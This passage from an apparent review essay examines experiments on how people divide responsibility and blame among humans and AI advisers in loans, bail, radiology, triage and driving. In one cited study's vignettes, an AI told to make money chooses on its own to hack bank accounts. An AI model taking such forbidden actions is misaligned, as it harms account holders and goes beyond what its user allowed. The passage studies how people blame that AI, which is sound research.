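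The second study, also about another employee, found differences of 11 to 14 points in the same direction. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as a tool with little freedom to act otherwise, so they assign responsibility to the human. Participants rated the AI as less autonomous, and in the second study this accounted for about 44% of the effect (5.33 of 12.15 points). The evidence for this explanation is only moderate, because participants rated autonomy right after dividing responsibility, on the same kind of slider, and people tend to give consistent answers on consecutive sliders.

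The slider creates a bigger problem because it measures only your share of the responsibility relative to your teammate's. Suppose you would rate your own responsibility for the bad loans at 5 out of 10, whoever your teammate was. You would also give a human colleague 5, so your share is half. You would give an AI only 3, because you think it could hardly have done otherwise, so your share rises to 5/8, or about 63 on the slider, although you feel as responsible as before. The results could therefore mean that people take on more responsibility when they work with an AI, or only that they assign less to the AI than to a human.

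The studies had no condition in which participants worked alone, so they do not show that introducing an AI into a person's job makes that person feel more responsible than before. Someone who makes a loan decision alone would presumably accept nearly all the responsibility for it, while participants with an AI teammate gave themselves only about half.

Nyilasy and colleagues also claim that the effect is strong enough to overcome people's tendency to excuse themselves. In the fourth study, participants assigned themselves about 8 points less responsibility than they assigned another employee when the teammate was an AI, and about 10 points less when the teammate was human. The effect of the AI teammate was about as large, but in the opposite direction. However, nobody in these studies could lose a job or a bonus by accepting responsibility, so a loan officer facing dismissal might divide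 it differently.

### Why the results differ

The experiments had people do different things and compared them with different alternatives.

| Task | Who took the last step | What the researchers compared | Participants' own responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing a delivery drone | participant | one option with several | lower with one option |
| Deciding on drone attacks | participant | AI with no AI | lower with AI |
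| Moral dilemmas | participant | advice with no advice | little or no clear change |
| Choosing a donation | participant or delegate | delegating to an AI with delegating to a human | lower after delegating, especially to an AI |
| Bank loans in a team | unclear | AI teammate with human teammate | larger share with AI |

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what AI advice is being compared with. Suppose the judge would rate her responsibility at 90 out of 100 if she decided alone, 75 after following software and 60 after following a colleague. Researchers would be right to report that AI lowers felt responsibility by 15 points compared with no advice, and also that it raises felt responsibility by 15 points compared with a colleague's advice. The findings on the cadets and the loan teams could be consistent for the same reason.

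The donation and loan experiments got opposite results even though both compared an AI with a human. This may be because taking part in a decision differs from delegating it. The imagined loan officers were still on the team when the mistake happened, so they could assume that it had been their job to catch it. People who delegated a donation had no further role and never learned which charity got the money. They also rated their responsibility directly, without dividing it between two parties.

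Incentives probably matter as well. People who delegated the die roll could earn more money, and people who delegated the donation could avoid a hard choice. Participants in the loan stories had nothing to gain by passing the blame. Even allowing for these differences, the evidence is mixed. Hüholt cites an earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel that found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams of humans and machines.

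A judge who uses a risk score receives advice but still makes the final decision, so the experiments with cadets and moral dilemmas are the closest to her situation. They suggest that her sense of responsibility would fall somewhat or stay about the same. The drone experiment suggests it would fall further if she could only approve what the system proposed. The participants in these experiments were not judges, and their decisions did not send anyone to jail.

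Researchers could compare these situations properly by giving the same bail case to people who decide alone, people who take advice from software or a court officer, and people who delegate the decision to one or the other. Participants would rate their own responsibility and that of the adviser or delegate on separate scales. Random assignment would prevent the people most reluctant to decide from all ending up among the delegators.

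If a court only wants to know whether its judges still think for themselves, it could test this more directly by adding a few invented files to a training day. In one of them, the software would have counted a dismissed charge as a conviction, and the court could see how many judges notice. A judge who misses the error was not exercising much control, however responsible she felt.

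## How others assign blame to an advised decision-maker

Suppose the judge ignores the score of 7 and releases the burglary defendant, who breaks into a shop a month later. The local newspaper prints her name next to the software's recommendation to detain him. Readers may blame her more than they would have without the software, because she had a warning. They might blame her less if she had followed a recommendation to release him. Or they might not care about the software, because the county pays her to decide.

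The legal scholar Harry Surden expects the first two reactions. He argues that adopting the recommendation is safer for a judge, who can always point to the score if something goes wrong. So far, experiments support this worry much more strongly for radiologists than for judges.

### Human and AI advisers in bail cases

Lima and colleagues ran two bail experiments with about 200 people each. In the first, early-career judges got advice from either an AI program or another human judge. In the second, an AI program or a human judge made the decision alone. Each participant read eight cases, four with an AI and four with a human, and rated from −3 to 3 how much they agreed with statements about the different kinds of responsibility. In the first experiment, these statements were about the adviser, not the judge who received the advice.

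The table gives how many points higher participants rated the human than the AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Kind of responsibility | As adviser | As decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Power (having the skills) | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Task | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Obligation | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Answerability | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Cause | 0.12 | 0.09 |
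| Blame | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.46* |
| Liability | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Participants thought humans had more authority, skill and duties than AI, but they blamed the two to a similar degree. They agreed most strongly with the statements about answerability, so they expected a program to justify its advice much as a person would. They gave blame and liability the lowest ratings, and the gap in blame may be small partly because few participants wanted to blame either humans or AI.

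Lima and colleagues explain the similar blame with the Path Model of Blame, in which people first ask whether someone caused a bad event and then whether the person intended it. If the person did not intend it, people ask whether the person should have prevented it and could have done so. Lima and colleagues think the human and the AI received similar blame because participants saw them as similar causes. But nobody in these stories intended a new crime, so the questions about duty and ability should also have mattered, and participants rated the AI lower on both. The model therefore seems to predict less blame for the AI than participants gave it.

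The content of the advice mattered much more than its source. Participants gave advisers who recommended release 0.88 points more blame than advisers who recommended jail, about eight times the gap between human and AI advisers. For decision-makers, the difference was 1.13 points. This comparison is rough, because participants saw a statement about blame only for some combinations of advice and outcome. Still, it fits the worry that the public notices a mistaken release more than a mistaken detention.

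The judge in the first experiment always followed the advice, and nobody rated her responsibility. The results therefore show how people see a judge's adviser, but not whether the advice reduces or increases the blame the judge receives.

### A radiologist who missed what the software found

Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology and law at Brown University, and his colleagues examined how people blame the person who receives the advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

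The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes.

In the brain case, the radiologist missed a bleed in every version of the story. Over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with the AI therefore hurt the radiologist more than agreeing with it helped him.

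Jurors' reaction may be reasonable. If software found the bleed, it was probably visible, and a warning gives a careful radiologist a reason to look harder. But a radiologist has a much better excuse for ignoring alarms that are wrong half the time than for ignoring alarms that are almost never wrong. Jurors who don't know how often the alarms are wrong have to guess, and Bernstein suspects that people often think of AI as "magic".

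Telling mock jurors how often the AI makes errors made them more lenient toward the radiologist. One such measure is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls clear that do contain an abnormality. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, giving jurors this rate reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

Bernstein's explanation is that people sympathize more with radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it can be wrong. This makes sense for a radiologist who rejected a warning, but it cannot explain the drop to a third, because the radiologist in that case had agreed with the AI. Perhaps jurors learned that the AI rarely misses a bleed and concluded that this one must have been hard to see.

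### A judge who ignored an algorithm

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested predictions like Surden's in two preregistered experiments. In their story, a judge sentences a man to probation for repeated drunk driving, and the man then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The judge either decides alone or gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison, which the judge rejects, so the decision and the death are the same in every version. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

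The first experiment had 2,765 participants from two samples of the American population. They blamed a judge who followed the algorithm slightly more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale, or about 0.8 points. The increase was about 6% for a judge who overrode it. The difference between following and overriding was not significant, and neither was the difference between the algorithm and the probation officer. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge.

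The second experiment, with 1,423 new participants, compared only a judge who decided alone with one who followed or overrode the algorithm. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and none was significant. Both experiments count against the idea that following an algorithm protects a judge from blame.

The evidence that overriding the advice carries no extra penalty is good but not conclusive. The first experiment had roughly 350 people in each version that involved advice, which gave it about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. It would almost certainly have detected a penalty as large as the one the radiologist faced. If each juror finds against a radiologist when his conduct seems bad enough, raising the share who do so from 50% to 75% takes a shift of about 0.67 standard deviations in how bad it seems.

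Blame also varied with people's trust in experts. In the second experiment, people who trusted experts most blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than people who trusted experts least. They blamed a judge who followed it about 17% less, though that relationship was not statistically significant. A judge who overrides the algorithm may therefore face more criticism from voters who trust experts.

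Ozer and colleagues also investigated why following an algorithm did not help the judge. Participants who read about a judge following it were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who said this assigned more blame. In their analysis, this view accounts for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm. However, that effect was not significant in the second experiment, and they warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust. It is still plausible that people see following software as a failure to do the job, and one participant commented that judges "hold the office".

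These results give some reason to doubt Albright's suggestion that judges in Kentucky expected to share the blame, though judges might expect this even if they are wrong. A real scandal may also affect people differently from a short story. Ozer and colleagues found no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge, but their participants had not repeatedly seen a rival's adverts about the warning the judge ignored, as real voters might.

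### Why disagreement costs radiologists more

The two sets of results look like this side by side:

| | Radiologist | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | He missed a brain bleed | A man on probation killed a pedestrian |
| What participants decided | Whether to side with the patient | How much blame the judge deserved |
| No AI | 56% sided with the patient | Baseline |
| Followed or agreed with mistaken AI | 50% | 9% of the scale above baseline, then no significant difference |
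| Overrode AI that gave a correct warning | Nearly 75% | 6% above baseline, then no significant difference |

One likely reason for the difference is that people can check that the radiologist was wrong. The bleed is on the scan, the AI found it, and the radiologist said it wasn't there. The pedestrian's death shows that the man was dangerous, but it does not prove the judge wrong in the same way, because the algorithm's advice to imprison him also depended on a view about how much risk justifies taking away someone's liberty.

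The participants also answered different questions. Mock jurors in a malpractice case must decide whether a radiologist took enough care, and a warning he ignored is direct evidence about that. A general rating of blame may depend more on how terrible the death was. People might give two judges the same blame rating and still say, if asked, that only the one who ignored a warning had broken a professional duty.

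People may also expect different things from the two jobs. A patient mostly wants the radiologist to find the bleed and doesn't much care whether software helps. But people expect judges to use their own judgment, so they may see relying on software as careful in a radiologist and lazy in a judge. The judge's story also includes a drunk driver, who is an obvious person to blame and may have drawn attention away from the advice the judge received.

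The advice experiment by Leib and colleagues suggests that people are penalised for more than factual mistakes. On average, evaluators used 5.41 of 20 available points to punish someone who had kept all the money instead of giving any to the charity without receiving advice, 4.34 when the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 when the person had ignored generous advice. Following selfish advice therefore reduced punishment somewhat and ignoring generous advice increased it, as Surden's argument would predict, but this was equally true of human and AI advice.

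The generous advice can't be checked against a scan, but most evaluators probably agreed that it was right. The penalty may therefore depend on whether onlookers agree about what the decision-maker should have done. People agree easily about a visible bleed and fairly easily about keeping money from a charity, but much less easily about probation. The study designs may also explain the difference in results. Each of Leib's evaluators saw every combination of advice and choice, which made the advice hard to overlook, while each of Ozer's participants saw only one.

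The studies differ in too many ways to settle which explanation is right. A better test would make the medical advice hard to check and the legal advice easy to check. Mock jurors could assess a surgeon who rejected an AI's advice to operate in a case where good surgeons disagree. Other participants could assess a judge who ignored an alert that the defendant was wanted in another state, which a clerk could have confirmed with one phone call. If checkability is what matters, the penalty for rejecting the advice should shrink for the surgeon and appear for the judge.

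### Deferring to the AI or documenting care

Hospitals may be able to reduce the radiologist's penalty by changing when he reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that Bernstein and his colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. They gave 282 mock jurors the brain case, in which the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist found no bleed. In one version he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

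Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he made one reading, compared with 53% when he made two. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Unlike the first version, the second had the radiologist look twice and form his first opinion without the AI. Jurors may have valued the extra look, the independent opinion or both. A hospital would want to know which, because the two take very different amounts of time. Only flagged scans need a second look after a warning, but every scan would have to be read before seeing the AI's result, because nobody knows in advance which ones the AI will flag.

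Without such a procedure, the safest course for the radiologist is often to go along with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He points out that such deference leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients. A radiologist who always deferred to the emergency AI service described earlier would have been wrong about roughly one flagged patient in five.

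Pressure to defer will benefit patients if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the radiologist. But jurors who don't know the error rates will put the same pressure on him whether the AI is excellent or mediocre. They also put more pressure on him to avoid missed diagnoses than unnecessary scans, because a patient who has an unnecessary second scan is much less likely to sue than a patient with brain damage.

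Documenting care is a better response than automatic deference, provided that the care is real. Jurors in the experiment could take it as fact that the radiologist had read the scan twice, but jurors in a real case would have to rely on a record, and a tired radiologist can tick a box marked "first reading complete" after a two-second glance. If many did so, the records would protect hospitals from lawsuits but would not prevent missed bleeds. Even a genuine second reading did not help the patient in the experiment's scenario.

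A judge could do something similar by writing down her own view of the burglary defendant before she opens the risk score. This might reassure people who worry that she lets the software decide, though the judge experiments did not test whether it would. It would also give the court a record of how often the score changes her mind.

### Blame for a nurse who supervises a triage system

Radiologists and judges make the decision themselves, but some people only supervise an automated system. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, reports two experiments on such supervisors, with 780 participants in total. In the scenario, an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the AI, a nurse, the hospital's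 IT staff who designed the system and the board that commissioned it.

The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared three arrangements:

- In the loop: the system's decisions take effect only if the nurse approves them.
- On the loop: the system decides, and the nurse intervenes when necessary.
- Out of the loop: the system runs without human control once the hospital has deployed it.

Participants rated the nurse almost equally responsible whether she had to approve decisions or could only intervene. When she was out of the loop, they rated her more than 1.39 standard deviations less responsible. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility hardly varied.

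With about 87 people per arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the first two nurses, so it shows only that people blamed them about equally. The finding still matters because lawmakers and scholars treat the distinction between approving decisions and monitoring them as important. A nurse who approves each decision has to look at every patient at least briefly, while one who only monitors may have two hundred patients on a screen and miss one who is dying. If a hospital switched from approval to monitoring, its nurses would have less chance of catching a mistake, but onlookers would probably blame them about as much.

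The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When the system did not meet them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The researchers call this effect pronounced, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

Blame ratings for the nurse did not differ significantly between the well-designed and the badly designed system. When the design was bad, participants blamed the people above her more, but did not blame her less. This partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the nurse stays responsible for a system that others built badly, although the people who built and bought it were also blamed.

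Participants were arguably unfair to the decision-maker if she saw only a green label on a screen, but not if the patient was grey and sweating in front of her.

### How much of the blame goes to the adviser

In the judge experiments, participants blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge less. Driving experiments suggest the opposite. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) gave 746 people stories about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The assistant was either active or switched off, it communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated responsibility on a 200-point scale.

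After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active than if it was off, and they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. When the driver avoided the crash, his rating was 43 points lower with an active assistant, and the assistant's was 137 points higher. An active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the crash was avoided than when it happened, so the assistant received much more credit than blame. Whether it spoke or vibrated made no significant difference, and participants described it as a tool throughout.

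People gave the active assistant and the driver about equal credit for avoiding the crash. Similarly, in the bail experiments, people praised human and AI advisers about equally, but they praised human decision-makers more than AI ones. People seem willing to credit a machine for good advice even if they hesitate to praise it for a decision.

Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the crash story with a warning system that did not use AI. They conclude that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved. Participants fairly clearly did not hold the non-AI device more responsible when it was active, but they may have held the driver less responsible. His average rating fell by 17 points (confidence interval about 6 to 29), although the main statistical model found no significant effect. The AI and non-AI devices were also tested in separate studies, so an experiment that randomly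 assigned participants to one or the other would be more convincing.

Whether an adviser is human or AI seems to have only a small effect on how people divide responsibility between the adviser and the decision-maker. After each punishment decision, evaluators in a study by Leib and colleagues divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. When the decision-maker had followed generous advice, the averages were 37.5 and 35.0. These differences are statistically significant, but Leib and colleagues describe the measure as exploratory.

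The decision to follow the advice mattered about ten times as much. When a selfish person had ignored generous advice from a human, the adviser's average share of responsibility was only 15.9. A low figure is sensible, but it arguably should have been zero, because an adviser whose generous advice is ignored has done nothing to be responsible for. Some evaluators may have thought the advice should have been more persuasive, or may have avoided the end of the scale.

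*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, used separate ratings for each party instead of dividing a fixed total. Its stories describe the hacking of bank accounts and vary who had the idea and who carried it out. The table shows average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
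|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells the human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells the human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the illegal method, hacking. When the human and the AI both knew about the hacking, participants blamed the human more, whether the human ordered it or carried it out. They also blamed a human more than an AI for making the same choice. The human who chose hacking received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able to refuse an instruction.

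The third story is the closest to advice, because an AI proposes an action and a person takes it. The AI gets 57 of the 144 points of blame, or about 40%. This is close to the 36% that Leib's evaluators gave an AI adviser, although this story is about a crime and the ratings come from separate scales. The person's blame is still very high in absolute terms, so a judge is unlikely to escape much blame by saying that the software told her to do it. But people know that hacking a bank is wrong, while a judge who follows a risk score usually has good reason to think she is doing her job.

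Another experiment added a developer who had skipped safety tests before releasing the AI. This reduced how much participants blamed the user who had asked the AI to make money, even though in this version he had also left it unsupervised. It barely changed how much they blamed the AI. Similarly, people might blame a judge less if the newspaper also reported that the vendor never tested its software.

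### What lay blame can justify

A hospital deciding whether to settle a lawsuit needs to know what jurors are likely to decide, whether or not they would be right. Experiments with lay people are good evidence of this, although real jurors deliberate and hear from lawyers on both sides. An AI vendor could also learn from these experiments that it should be ready to explain its error rates in court.

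Lay judgments also matter for legitimacy, which is whether people accept that a system of rules has a right to govern them. The triage researchers argue that if rules assign responsibility in ways ordinary people find strange, they may seem arbitrary and people may be less willing to comply. This gives lawmakers a reason to know what the public thinks and to explain themselves when they depart from it, but not a reason to punish a nurse whenever the public would like to.

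Some people might go further and say that, because blame is a human practice, being blameworthy just means that people generally judge you to be. Lima and colleagues partly lean toward this view. They treat morality as a human construct and suggest that holding AI systems responsible alongside their users and designers may be inevitable. But they also acknowledge the view that an AI is not an appropriate target for blame.

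The problem with this view is that people sometimes fail to meet the standards of their own practice of blaming. Most people accept that nobody deserves blame for what they could not have known or prevented, and that a person's blame should not depend on how someone else describes the AI system. Yet Carro and Lagnado found that average blame for a user who had asked an AI to make money fell from 50 to 28 when the story divided the AI into a language model and a separate tool that acts on its instructions. The user made the same request and had the same knowledge in both versions, so at least one of those averages must be a poor guide to how much blame he deserves.

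The radiology verdicts raise a similar problem. When the radiologist had read the images twice, 53% of jurors found against him. A court can settle a case by majority vote, but the vote count does not change how careless he was.

Lay judgments still have some value as moral evidence. They deserve more weight when people know the relevant facts and don't change their judgment when only irrelevant details change. Jurors who know how often an AI is wrong are better placed to judge a radiologist than jurors who imagine that it never is. If most of the informed jurors still thought the radiologist had been careless, that would be a good reason to take the charge seriously.

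A judgment made without such facts could easily harm Dr Amin, who sent a patient home because she had no way to check the software's reading. The triage results suggest that many people would blame her even if the hospital's system was badly designed, so the hospital might face little public criticism for making her the scapegoat. An inquiry could make that harder by publishing what was on her screen, who else was on duty that night and how often the software misses a bleed.
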